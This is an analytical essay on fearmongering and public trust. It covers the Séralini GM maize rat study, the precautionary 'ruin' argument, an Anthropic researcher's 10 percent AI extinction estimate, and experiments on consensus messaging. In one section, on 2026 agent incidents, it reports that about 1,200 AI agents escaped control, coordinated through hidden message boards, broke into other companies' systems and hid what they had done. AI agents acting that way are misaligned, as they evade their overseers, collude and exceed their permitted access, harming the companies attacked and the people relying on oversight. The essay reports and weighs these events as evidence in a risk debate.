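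The team reported that treated females died sooner and developed more breast tumours. In the republished version, *Long-term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide and a Roundup-tolerant genetically modified maize* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014), five of the ten control females had breast tumours, compared with eight of the ten that ate the most unsprayed GM maize. If the maize had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 17 percent of the time.

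Combining all nine treated groups makes the result look stronger. Of the 90 treated females, 72 had breast tumours, and chance would produce such a gap only about 5 percent of the time. But the comparison depends on the same ten control rats, and tumours were one of many things the team measured. The results don't follow a simple pattern by dose either. Six of the ten males on the lowest dose of Roundup had serious kidney disease, but three did on the highest dose, as in the control group. Séralini and colleagues suggested that Roundup disturbs hormones, which can have stronger effects at low doses.

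The control rats also seem to have been lucky. The team used Sprague-Dawley rats, a strain that often develops tumours in old age. Bjørn Lomborg pointed out in Project Syndicate in 2012 that about half of untreated Sprague-Dawley rats normally die within two years. Only five of Séralini's 20 control rats (25 percent) did. Just under 40 percent of the treated rats died, which is still lower than the usual rate for untreated rats.

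Séralini replied that Monsanto had used the same strain and had also taken blood measurements from ten rats per group. This is a reasonable answer to critics who accepted Monsanto's study without complaint. But Monsanto's study lasted 90 days, which is too short for most of these rats to develop tumours. Standard cancer studies use at least 50 rats per group, and Séralini said he had not designed his as a cancer study.

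The European Food Safety Authority and six EU countries assessed the paper and found that its data did not support its conclusions, according to EFSA's *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data*. That November, Séralini's team conceded that the groups were too small to draw conclusions about cancer and mortality. A year later, the journal's editor, A. Wallace Hayes, asked them to withdraw the paper. They refused, and the journal retracted it, as Scientific American's *Study Linking Genetically Modified Corn to Rat Tumors Is Retracted* reported.

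Hayes had examined the raw data and found no fraud. He called the results "inconclusive", which is an unusual reason for a retraction. In *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013), Retraction Watch took him to mean that the journal should never have published the paper. Séralini's group blamed Monsanto and later, in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, called the episode a historic example of conflicts of interest. They had some grounds to complain about the retraction, because the journal's reviewers had known about the small groups of rats when they accepted the paper. But the small groups were a weakness of the study whether or not the retraction was fair.

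Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study in June 2014. Its editor said he wanted to allow open discussion and was not endorsing the content. Later research did not support the alarm about the maize. *Transcriptome and metabolome analysis of liver and kidneys of rats* (Mesnage, Arno and colleagues, 2017), which Séralini co-authored, examined gene activity in organs from the same animals. The results did not distinguish the rats that ate GM maize from the controls. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) tested NK603 in another strain of rat and found no harm.

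Séralini probably believed his results, and his call for longer feeding studies was reasonable. The way he released the results is the best evidence for the charge of fearmongering. Reporters who wanted to see the paper early had to agree in writing not to consult other scientists about it. The public saw photographs of treated rats with huge tumours, but not of the untreated rats that also had them. Both choices made it harder for people to learn how uncertain the results were. Russia blocked imports of Monsanto's maize, and French ministers threatened to seek a ban. Even after conceding that the groups were too small, Séralini maintained his conclusions.

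The slogan "Frankenfood" is harder to test because it isn't a claim. Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined it in a 1992 letter to the *New York Times* about the US government's lenient rules for GM food. As a joke about careless inventors, it was fair comment. Campaigners who put it on placards spread alarm by suggesting that the food was monstrous, but they didn't say what harm it would do or how likely that harm was, so no feeding study could prove them wrong.

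### The argument from ruin

Some opponents of GM crops made a more careful argument that didn't require evidence that anyone had been harmed. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when an action could cause ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct.

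They argue first that small risks add up. If an action has probability *p* of causing ruin and people repeat it *n* times, the chance of ruin at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 each time, that chance reaches 63 percent after 10,000 repetitions. Second, they treat the harm from ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that anyone who wants to take such a risk must first show with near-certainty that it is safe.

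Critics usually reply that this rule would forbid too much, since nothing is perfectly safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, including doing nothing. Taleb and colleagues answer that their rule covers only harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. It doesn't cover crossing the road carelessly, for example, because one person's accident doesn't cause everyone else to be run over. They exempt vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power for the same reason. They include GM crops because engineered genes can spread to wild plants and farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas.

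That answer deals with crossing the road, but the argument has other weaknesses. The formula assumes an independent risk each time, whereas the danger from a particular GM maize may be more like a gun that is either loaded or empty. If it is empty, pulling the trigger 10,000 times is harmless, and each safe pull is some evidence that it is empty.

Taleb and colleagues also say that biologists have no special authority on the risk of ruin, just as a carpenter has none on the odds at roulette. But someone has to find out whether ruin is possible at all. Whether a gene from maize could spread through wild plants and destroy an ecosystem is a biological question that probability theory can't answer.

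The biggest problem with the argument is that it treats the possible harm as infinite. If Golden Rice could save a million children but had a one in a trillion chance of destroying the world's ecosystems, a government following the argument would have to let the children die. Few people would accept that. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine "deceitful" and compare it to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, but the comparison works only if GM crops have a realistic chance of causing such destruction.

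Their argument suits AI better than GM maize. Human extinction is ruin, and software can copy itself around the world much faster than a crop can spread. But if any probability above zero were enough, anyone who mentioned extinction would pass the fourth question, however far-fetched their story. The size of the harm is a good reason to investigate a small probability, but the investigation is still necessary.

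### Hubinger's estimate

Critics object most to Hubinger's number. Gold (2026) writes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Nobody has observed an AI extinction, so Gold thinks such figures are personal judgments that look like measurements. He wants AI researchers to warn people without numbers.

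He is right that the evidence doesn't support a particular figure. But without a number, "a serious risk" could mean 1 percent to one reader and 50 percent to another. Hubinger could have broken his estimate into steps, so that critics could check each one and say which was wrong. With invented numbers, he might have given a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50 percent chance that nobody knows how to control it by then, and a 40 percent chance that it kills everyone if both happen. Multiplying these gives 10 percent.

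Hubinger did state some of his uncertainty. He wrote that he "personally" held this view, and Gaydio quotes his caveat that "the risk from present models is low". He worried that AI would soon build smarter versions of itself. But GDN Online notes that he did not explain how such a system would kill everyone, which is a large gap in a warning about human extinction.

Some of his critics were also careless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, rightly observes that a percentage makes the claim sound scientific, but then describes the claim as a greater than 10 percent chance of destruction "by 2030". Hubinger had said within the next decade. Jacob Coxon, not Hubinger, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade, and he gave no probability.

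The alarm would be proportionate even if Hubinger's number were far too high. Ten percent of the world's population is more than 800 million people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Someone who thinks Hubinger's number is 100 times too high should therefore still want governments to take the problem seriously, though this would not follow if it were a million times too high.

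Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable". Hubinger's version is less vague because it has a date and a probability, but it will still be hard to tell whether he was wrong, since extinction would leave nobody to check and survival would be only weak evidence against him. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. The first has given survival a 90 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent, so if everyone is still alive in 2036, the observer should favour the second person by only about 53 to 47.

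Smaller forecasts are easier to check. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Radiologists still have jobs, and Hinton has admitted he was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026). His admission counts in his favour on the fifth question, but the failed forecast is a reason to be cautious about his other predictions.

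Hubinger's warning was not fearmongering in the way Cantrill's prank was. He believed it, admitted that current models posed little risk, and had good grounds for saying that nobody has a plan to control superintelligence. But he was careless to publish such a frightening number without showing how he reached it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Hubinger wrote after the summer's break-ins by AI companies' agents. The most serious case began during a test at OpenAI. Futrelle (2026) writes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that about 1,200 agents took part, coordinated through hidden message boards and tried to cover up what they had done. He adds that they did not display superhuman intelligence.

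These incidents are evidence for part of the forecast. AI agents have now escaped control, worked together and hidden their tracks, all of which a sceptic could have called speculation before 2026. But the incidents don't show that agents would try to kill people, or that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the OpenAI case, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She knows the details better than almost anyone, so her alarm deserves attention. Her percentage has the same weakness as Hubinger's, because nobody knows what a full takeover would require or whether the remaining steps are harder than the earlier ones.

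Others thought the reaction had gone too far. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, grants that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the public conversation that September "absurd and irresponsible". Kaplan, interviewed by Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, accepted that AI carries real risks but rejected the predictions of doom. Both positions are compatible with the incidents. It is much harder to defend the critics who, as Futrelle complains, dismissed the reports as marketing. Even if OpenAI hoped to gain from reporting the attacks, other companies' systems had been attacked.

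### False reassurance

People can also go beyond the evidence by telling the public not to worry. Smoking is the classic case. In 1954, when medical organisations had begun to accept that cigarettes caused lung cancer, only 41 percent of Americans thought the two were linked. Shelomi reports that cigarette companies then drove that share down, and that in 1960 two-thirds of doctors still didn't believe cigarettes caused lung cancer. The five questions apply equally well to reassurance, where the fourth is whether the speaker's calm is in proportion to the risk.

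False reassurance can also come from people with nothing to sell. Gowers admits that he avoided thinking about extinction from AI, partly because he feared it would force him to face unwelcome moral responsibilities. He had dismissed the danger with the first objections that came to mind, without checking whether anyone had answered them. He remains very uncertain, but he now wants people who dismiss the risk to address the existing answers to those objections.

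The psychologist Steven Pinker has faced a harsher version of the charge. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called his public writing on AI "dishonorable". In reply to an earlier attack, Pinker had said he was mainly offering reasonable arguments for thinking AI might not be so dangerous. He returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The distinction is useful because a person can want careful engineering without expecting extinction, but it is reassuring only to the extent that careful engineering will be enough.

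In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) tested the common reassurance that AI's abilities are mostly hype by comparing forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

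Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 made the biggest error. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be 28 years early.

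Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Forecasting a single year was easier than forecasting several decades.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI can't do something and won't learn to soon. They don't confirm the forecasts of catastrophe, because he scored predictions about abilities and revenue, not harm. Faster progress is evidence that superintelligence will arrive soon, but most of the disagreement is about what would happen after that. In the invented example above, faster progress might raise the chance of superintelligence within ten years from 50 to 80 percent, which would raise the chance of extinction from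 10 to 16 percent if nothing else changed. For someone who thought that uncontrolled superintelligence had only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would rise from 0.25 to 0.4 percent.

The effects on the wider world have also been smaller than the test scores might suggest. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. The most often quoted estimates of extinction risk come from the same researchers whose forecasts about mathematics were so far off. Their error suggests that those estimates could be badly wrong too, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

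### Whether scientific standing protects a speaker

Cantrill's prank worked because the pranksters were computer science students and their victims were not. He thinks the public has to trust experts to some extent because nobody can understand every technology. "When those domain experts sow fear, it is the fear that takes root," he writes in a passage that Coelho Mollo (2026) quotes. On this view, scientists have a greater duty to be careful because fewer people can check what they say.

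Séralini had a university post and a peer-reviewed paper, and governments reacted to it within days. An activist with the same photographs and no paper would probably have had much less effect. Séralini's standing made his carelessness more serious and did not protect him from the charge of fearmongering.

A person's scientific standing affects what critics accuse them of. Critics could accuse anti-GM campaigners of not understanding biology. They can hardly say that Hinton doesn't understand neural networks, so they accuse him of using his authority on that subject to frighten people about another.

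People who are still building AI face a different accusation. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats Hubinger's statement as a threat. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes a similar complaint in its headline. If Hubinger doesn't believe his estimate, he is frightening people for no good reason, but if he does, he works for a company taking a 10 percent risk with everyone's life, which is much worse than fearmongering.

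Hubinger answers that Anthropic is "trying its best", and he may think the danger would be greater if careful people left. Coxon avoided the accusation by resigning. Neither choice affects whether the warning is true, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that cigarettes cause cancer.

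## Whether the public follows what experts say

Cantrill thinks people are quick to believe experts who frighten them. Experts who tried to reassure people about GM food had a harder time convincing them. In 2016, about twenty years after GM crops went on sale, 39 percent of Americans still thought GM food was worse for their health than other food.

People may reject a scientific consensus because they don't know how widely scientists agree. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments on GM food, climate change and vaccines. They have run far fewer on AI, where experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe, so there is no consensus to tell people about.

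### What Americans thought scientists believed

*The New Food Fights* (Funk and Kennedy, 2016) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 1,480 American adults from May and June 2016. Only 14 percent thought almost all scientists agreed that GM food was safe to eat, while 28 percent thought more than half agreed and 53 percent thought half or fewer did. Psychologists call such an estimate "perceived consensus". Most of the estimates were far too low, since 88 percent of AAAS scientists had called GM food safe in Pew's earlier survey.

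Many people also doubted scientists' motives. Thirty percent said the best available evidence influenced research findings on GM food most of the time, and the same percentage said this about each of two other influences, researchers' desire to help their industries and their desire to advance their careers. People who think scientists work for the seed companies have little reason to feel reassured when scientists agree. Still, 35 percent trusted scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the health effects of GM food. No more than 10 percent trusted food industry leaders, the news media or elected officials that much.

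The people who worried most about GM food were about as aware of scientists' views as people who cared little about the issue. Among the 16 percent who cared a great deal, three-quarters thought GM food was worse for health. Yet half of the group believed that most scientists considered it safe, compared with 43 percent of people who cared little. That difference may be due to chance, since the group included only about 240 people. They also trusted scientists about as much as everyone else did, but they were more suspicious of industry. Half thought the desire to help industry influenced research findings most of the time, compared with 22 percent of people who cared little.

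Across the whole sample, people who thought GM food was harmful were especially likely to think that few scientists considered it safe. A survey can't show which belief came first. Some people may fear the food because they think scientists are divided, while others may assume that scientists share their doubts.

### How consensus messaging is meant to work

Consensus messaging means telling people how far experts agree, to inform or change their beliefs. The message is often a single sentence containing a percentage. This approach relies on two rules of thumb that most people use: experts are usually right, and a view shared by most of a group is probably correct.

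The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues set out the theory as a "gateway belief model". In the model, a message about scientific consensus first leads people to think that more scientists agree. They then become more likely to accept the claim themselves, then to worry about the problem, and finally to support public action on it. Van der Linden's team developed the model for climate change, where scientists are warning of a danger. For GM food, the later steps would instead be less worry and less support for bans.

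The best overall evidence comes from van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, who combined 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. They measured the effect of reading one message with a statistic called Hedges' g:

g = (average of the group that read the message − average of the group that didn't) ÷ standard deviation

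The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so researchers can use g to compare experiments that used different scales. The full formula also includes a slight correction for small samples.

Reading a message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised belief by only 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read a message gave a higher estimate of scientific agreement than about 71 percent of those who didn't, and scored higher on belief than only about 55 percent. With no effect, both figures would be 50 percent. The results for climate change and GM food were very similar, and there were too few experiments on vaccination to say much about it.

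If 37 percent of people think GM food is safe, as Pew found among American adults, an effect of 0.12 would raise that share to about 42 percent. That is a good gain from a single sentence, but most of the gap between scientists and the public would remain.

### Three tests on GM food

Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, show that the two effects can differ. They randomly assigned 696 psychology students in New Zealand to read that 97 percent of scientists agreed with a claim, to read that 63 percent did, or to read no such message. The claim was either that climate change is happening and caused by humans or that GM food is safe to eat. The students estimated the level of agreement before and after this step, then rated their own belief on a scale from 1 to 7.

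| What students read | Estimated agreement before | Estimated agreement after | Own belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of climate scientists agree | 79% | 92% | 5.47 |
| 63% of climate scientists agree | 79% | 67% | 5.44 |
| No message (climate) | 80% | 80% | 5.44 |
| 97% of food scientists agree GM food is safe | 57% | 87% | 4.37 |
| No message (GM food) | 57% | 58% | 4.02 |

The climate messages changed what students thought scientists believed but hardly affected what students believed themselves. Most already accepted climate change, so their own views had less room to shift. They were less sure about GM food, and the message there raised their own belief by about 0.3 standard deviations. Another message, that 63 percent of food scientists agreed, roughly matched what students already thought, so it changed nothing, and Kerr and Wilson dropped it from the rest of their analysis.

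Kerr and Wilson chose the 97 percent figure for GM food to match the climate message, rather than taking it from a survey. They admit that it is unlikely to be the true figure, so a real campaign could not honestly use it. They also made students type in the percentage they had just read, to check that they were paying attention, so some of the later estimates may simply reflect memory of that number.

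The experiment also provides only limited evidence for the gateway belief model. Kerr and Wilson found that the GM message raised students' estimates, and that students with higher estimates were more likely to think the food was safe. But they randomised only the message. Students who already favoured GM food might have been more willing to accept the 97 percent figure, which would produce the same pattern even if their estimates had no effect on their beliefs about safety.

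*When experts matter* (Lyons, Mérola and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger and more representative test, using a national sample of 5,087 people in Spain. Consensus messages about GM organisms raised both perceived consensus and belief that the organisms are safe, and reduced support for a ban. The effects were modest. Messages that reported a higher level of agreement were not consistently more effective, and none of the messages changed beliefs about vaccines. Misperceptions about GM organisms were particularly common in the sample, which may have left more room to change people's minds about them.

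Few of these experiments show what people do afterwards. In a large field study in the Czech Republic, more people took a COVID-19 vaccine after researchers told them it was broadly trusted, according to *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments*. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with more than 10,000 participants, found that the message slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made people more confident that scientists thought so, but had no other benefit.

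### People who have already made up their minds

Consensus messages may be least useful for the people scientists most want to persuade. Before Kerr and Wilson's study, a researcher named Dixon told Americans that 90 percent of scientists believed GM food was safe. According to Kerr and Wilson, his message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement but had no overall effect on their own beliefs about GM food. It worked better on people who already liked GM food than on those who didn't.

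A later American experiment used shortened versions of real documents instead of percentages. Some participants read about the National Academies' report or the Nobel laureates' letter. Others read the statement from Angelika Hilbeck's group, or an article in which Sheldon Krimsky and the journalist Tim Schwab accused members of the National Academies committee of conflicts of interest. A control group read about the history of baseball. Participants could tell that the first two documents were closer to what most scientists thought, but none of the four changed how worried people were about GM food, or even their estimates of how many scientists considered it safe. People who often bought food labelled as free of GM ingredients found the reassuring documents less representative and less convincing.

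This failure is only partly informative because each group had about 100 people, far too few to reliably detect an effect on belief as small as 0.12. But the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.55 on perceived consensus, and it didn't. The most likely explanation is that the documents contained no percentage for people to repeat. If so, some of the large effect in other experiments comes from participants repeating a number they have just read, and a report by an eminent committee may inform the public less than those experiments suggest.

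Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, had more success with opponents. They ran three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs about GM food or climate change. Some participants first saw an infographic about why scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise it, then read a news article about a consensus that contradicted their belief. This corrected more false beliefs about GM food than the article alone, but it may not have helped with climate change. In Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change*, van Stekelenburg suggests that Americans trust climate scientists less than biomedical scientists, so learning that climate scientists agree does less to change their minds.

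Another approach is to change who delivers the message and how. *Improving GM consensus acceptance through reduced reactance and climate change-based message targeting* describes messages for environmentalists, many of whom accept the science on climate change but reject it on GM food. First-person stories that connected the two issues were generally more effective than messages without a story.

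People sometimes react to pressure by clinging harder to their view, which psychologists call reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, found some sign of this but no evidence across studies that the messages backfire. In the 27-country test, the messages worked best on people who had underestimated the consensus, including those with little trust in climate scientists. This is hard to reconcile with Dixon's result, but the two studies dealt with different subjects, and people who distrust climate scientists may have had more to learn about what those scientists think. Overall, a consensus message is unlikely to do harm, but it probably won't change the mind of a determined opponent of GM food.

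Shelomi argues that the public, politicians and doctors usually accept a scientific consensus some time after it forms, and that the GM debate is now in the period between consensus and acceptance.

### Telling people that experts disagree

Nobody can honestly copy these messages to warn about an AI catastrophe. One could accurately tell people that about half of surveyed AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 percent or more, or that most think AI's benefits at least match its risks. The two statements would probably push people in opposite directions.

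*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts such as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton contributes to the public's conflicted view of AI. This is plausible, but the surveys the paper cites show only that experts and the public are both divided. People may have mixed feelings about AI because it helps them at work and also threatens their jobs, regardless of whether experts agree.

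No experiment appears to have shown people a divided panel of AI experts and measured what they then believed about catastrophe. Research on other subjects suggests that the effect would be small. Students in Kerr and Wilson's study lowered their estimate of agreement among climate scientists by about 11 points after reading the 63 percent figure, but kept their own beliefs. A meta-analysis of research on scientific uncertainty found that news of disagreement among experts made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (by 0.12 standard deviations) without making the source less credible. Admitting gaps in the evidence made the source very slightly more credible (by 0.09 standard deviations). Someone like Evan Hubinger could therefore probably say more about how unsure he is without losing his audience's trust.

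The closest test for AI is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which reports a series of informal polls of the American public. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and answered again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. AI Impacts found this interesting because people so often cite expert opinion in public to justify concern.

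The result may have occurred because an accurate account of expert opinion reassured respondents. A reader pointed out that the argument gave 5 percent as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction. Before reading anything, respondents had given an average of 24 percent and a median of 11. In the GM case, people were more worried than scientists and thought scientists were divided. If AI Impacts' respondents are typical, many people are also more worried about extinction than the median AI researcher is, and learning this could reassure them.

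### What happens when people hear the arguments

AI Impacts polled about 570 people in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Its list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, sets out the steps of each argument. One argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to take control of the future. The list also gives counterarguments, for example that it is unclear whether AI systems would tend to have bad goals.

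In the first round, respondents also saw the counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time. In the largest round, which did not include counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent. Chance could fairly easily explain this slight upward shift.

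AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and some of its results are a good reason not to take the rest too seriously. Respondents rated a decoy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, the third most compelling of the eleven. They also gave much lower probabilities when they chose from a set of ranges than when they typed a number. Only some rounds included the counterarguments, so the people who saw them may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

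A talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 had a larger effect on a friendlier audience. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence threatens everyone, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They could match both sets of answers for 89 of the about 180 people who came.

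The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The share of people who felt very or completely sure of their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 percent.

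These numbers show that a talk can change the estimates of people who chose to attend it, at least immediately afterward. There was no control group, and people who have just heard an hour of argument can guess which answer the speaker hopes for. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have found the talk less convincing. Respondents were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes a high estimate easier to give.

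The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried, whereas AI Impacts' respondents became less worried. One difference is that Soares was there to answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested testing this by printing a reply under each counterargument. If the reply cancels the effect, many people are responding to the existence of an objection rather than to its quality. That would matter for news coverage, because a reporter who quotes LeCun after Hinton usually gives neither of them a chance to reply.

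### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge that headlines about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one with both Americans and Britons. Each participant saw five headlines about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except in the control group, which saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the three kinds differed more in content than in tone.

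The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People still rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

The evidence against the distraction theory is good but not perfect. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the theory predicts, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. The larger third experiment found no such drop. The second result may have been a fluke, but the experiment would be worth repeating with people who see such headlines every day for months.

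People may believe a danger is real and still not act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI, and they think warnings about extinction are a poor way to do it. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives.

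An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which suggests that people don't ignore every large-scale danger and may just want to be able to picture it.

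This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them work. It measures what people say would influence them, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition. The test also does not show that the three psychological reasons explain the ranking.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the famous statements of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. But their paper came out before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which showed that warnings of extinction can get attention. It is not yet known whether such attention changes how people vote or protest.

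### Why some people reject the warning

Polls in 2023 found that between 59 and 70 percent of Americans agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction risk released that May. In a follow-up survey, researchers asked a new sample for their reasons and sorted the answers of the 31 percent who disagreed.

The most common reason, given by 36 percent of them, was that other problems mattered more. The statement probably encouraged this answer by putting AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They often cited climate change, which the statement left out. About 23 percent said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent that it was not a threat yet. About 9 percent thought people would keep AI under control, and only 3 percent called the idea science fiction. Distrust of the scientists and executives who had signed the statement was not among the recurring reasons, though people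 can't always say why they believe something.

Many of these people could probably support some action on AI risk. Someone who says that nuclear war matters more may still think AI is dangerous, and someone who said "not yet" in 2023 may have changed their mind since AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. Among younger respondents, 43 percent said that other problems came first, compared with 28 percent of older ones.

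### Whom people trust about AI

Survey evidence suggests that Americans' worry about AI does not come from scientists' warnings, since those who respect science most are not the most worried. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that scored 2,519 American adults on how far they accept science as an authority. About 48 percent of high scorers thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53 percent of low scorers. The gap was much wider on support for AI research, which three-quarters of high scorers and half of low scorers favored. High scorers were also twice as likely to expect large benefits for society.

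Part of that difference arises because the researchers' score includes confidence that science and technology are good for society. But there is no sign that deference to science was making people afraid of AI, at least before the events of 2026. People who respect science may never have heard of Hinton, or may have been listening to other scientists.

The same survey found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. But nearly equal shares, 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans, called AI very or extremely risky for society. This makes AI more like GM food, which also did not divide Americans by party, than like climate change. If AI researchers ever reach a consensus, messages about it might therefore meet less political resistance than messages about the climate consensus do.

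Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 42 percent said AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent said they did. This fits the American poll in which people preferred scientific organisations to technology companies as judges of whether to develop advanced AI.

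Distrust of this kind could make people take a warning from company staff more seriously, because an employee has admitted something that the company would rather hide. It could also lead them to dismiss the warning as advertising, as some commentators did with Hubinger's estimate. An inexpensive experiment could test this by showing three groups the same warning, attributed to an Anthropic employee, someone who had resigned from Anthropic, or a professor, but no such experiment seems to exist.

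In the experiment with shortened GM documents, participants thought the Nobel laureates' letter represented the scientific community about as well as the National Academies' report did, even though many of the laureates had never worked in biology. If people judge documents about AI the same way, they may not distinguish much between an open letter signed by famous people and an expert assessment such as the *International AI Safety Report*.

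No one appears to have tested what happens to trust in AI researchers when one of their warnings fails to come true. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues found that consensus messages shape people's views of climate scientists as well as of climate change, so a failed forecast would probably affect the forecaster's reputation. Researchers could test this now by telling half of a sample about Hinton's mistaken forecast for radiologists, then asking everyone how much they trust his warning about extinction.
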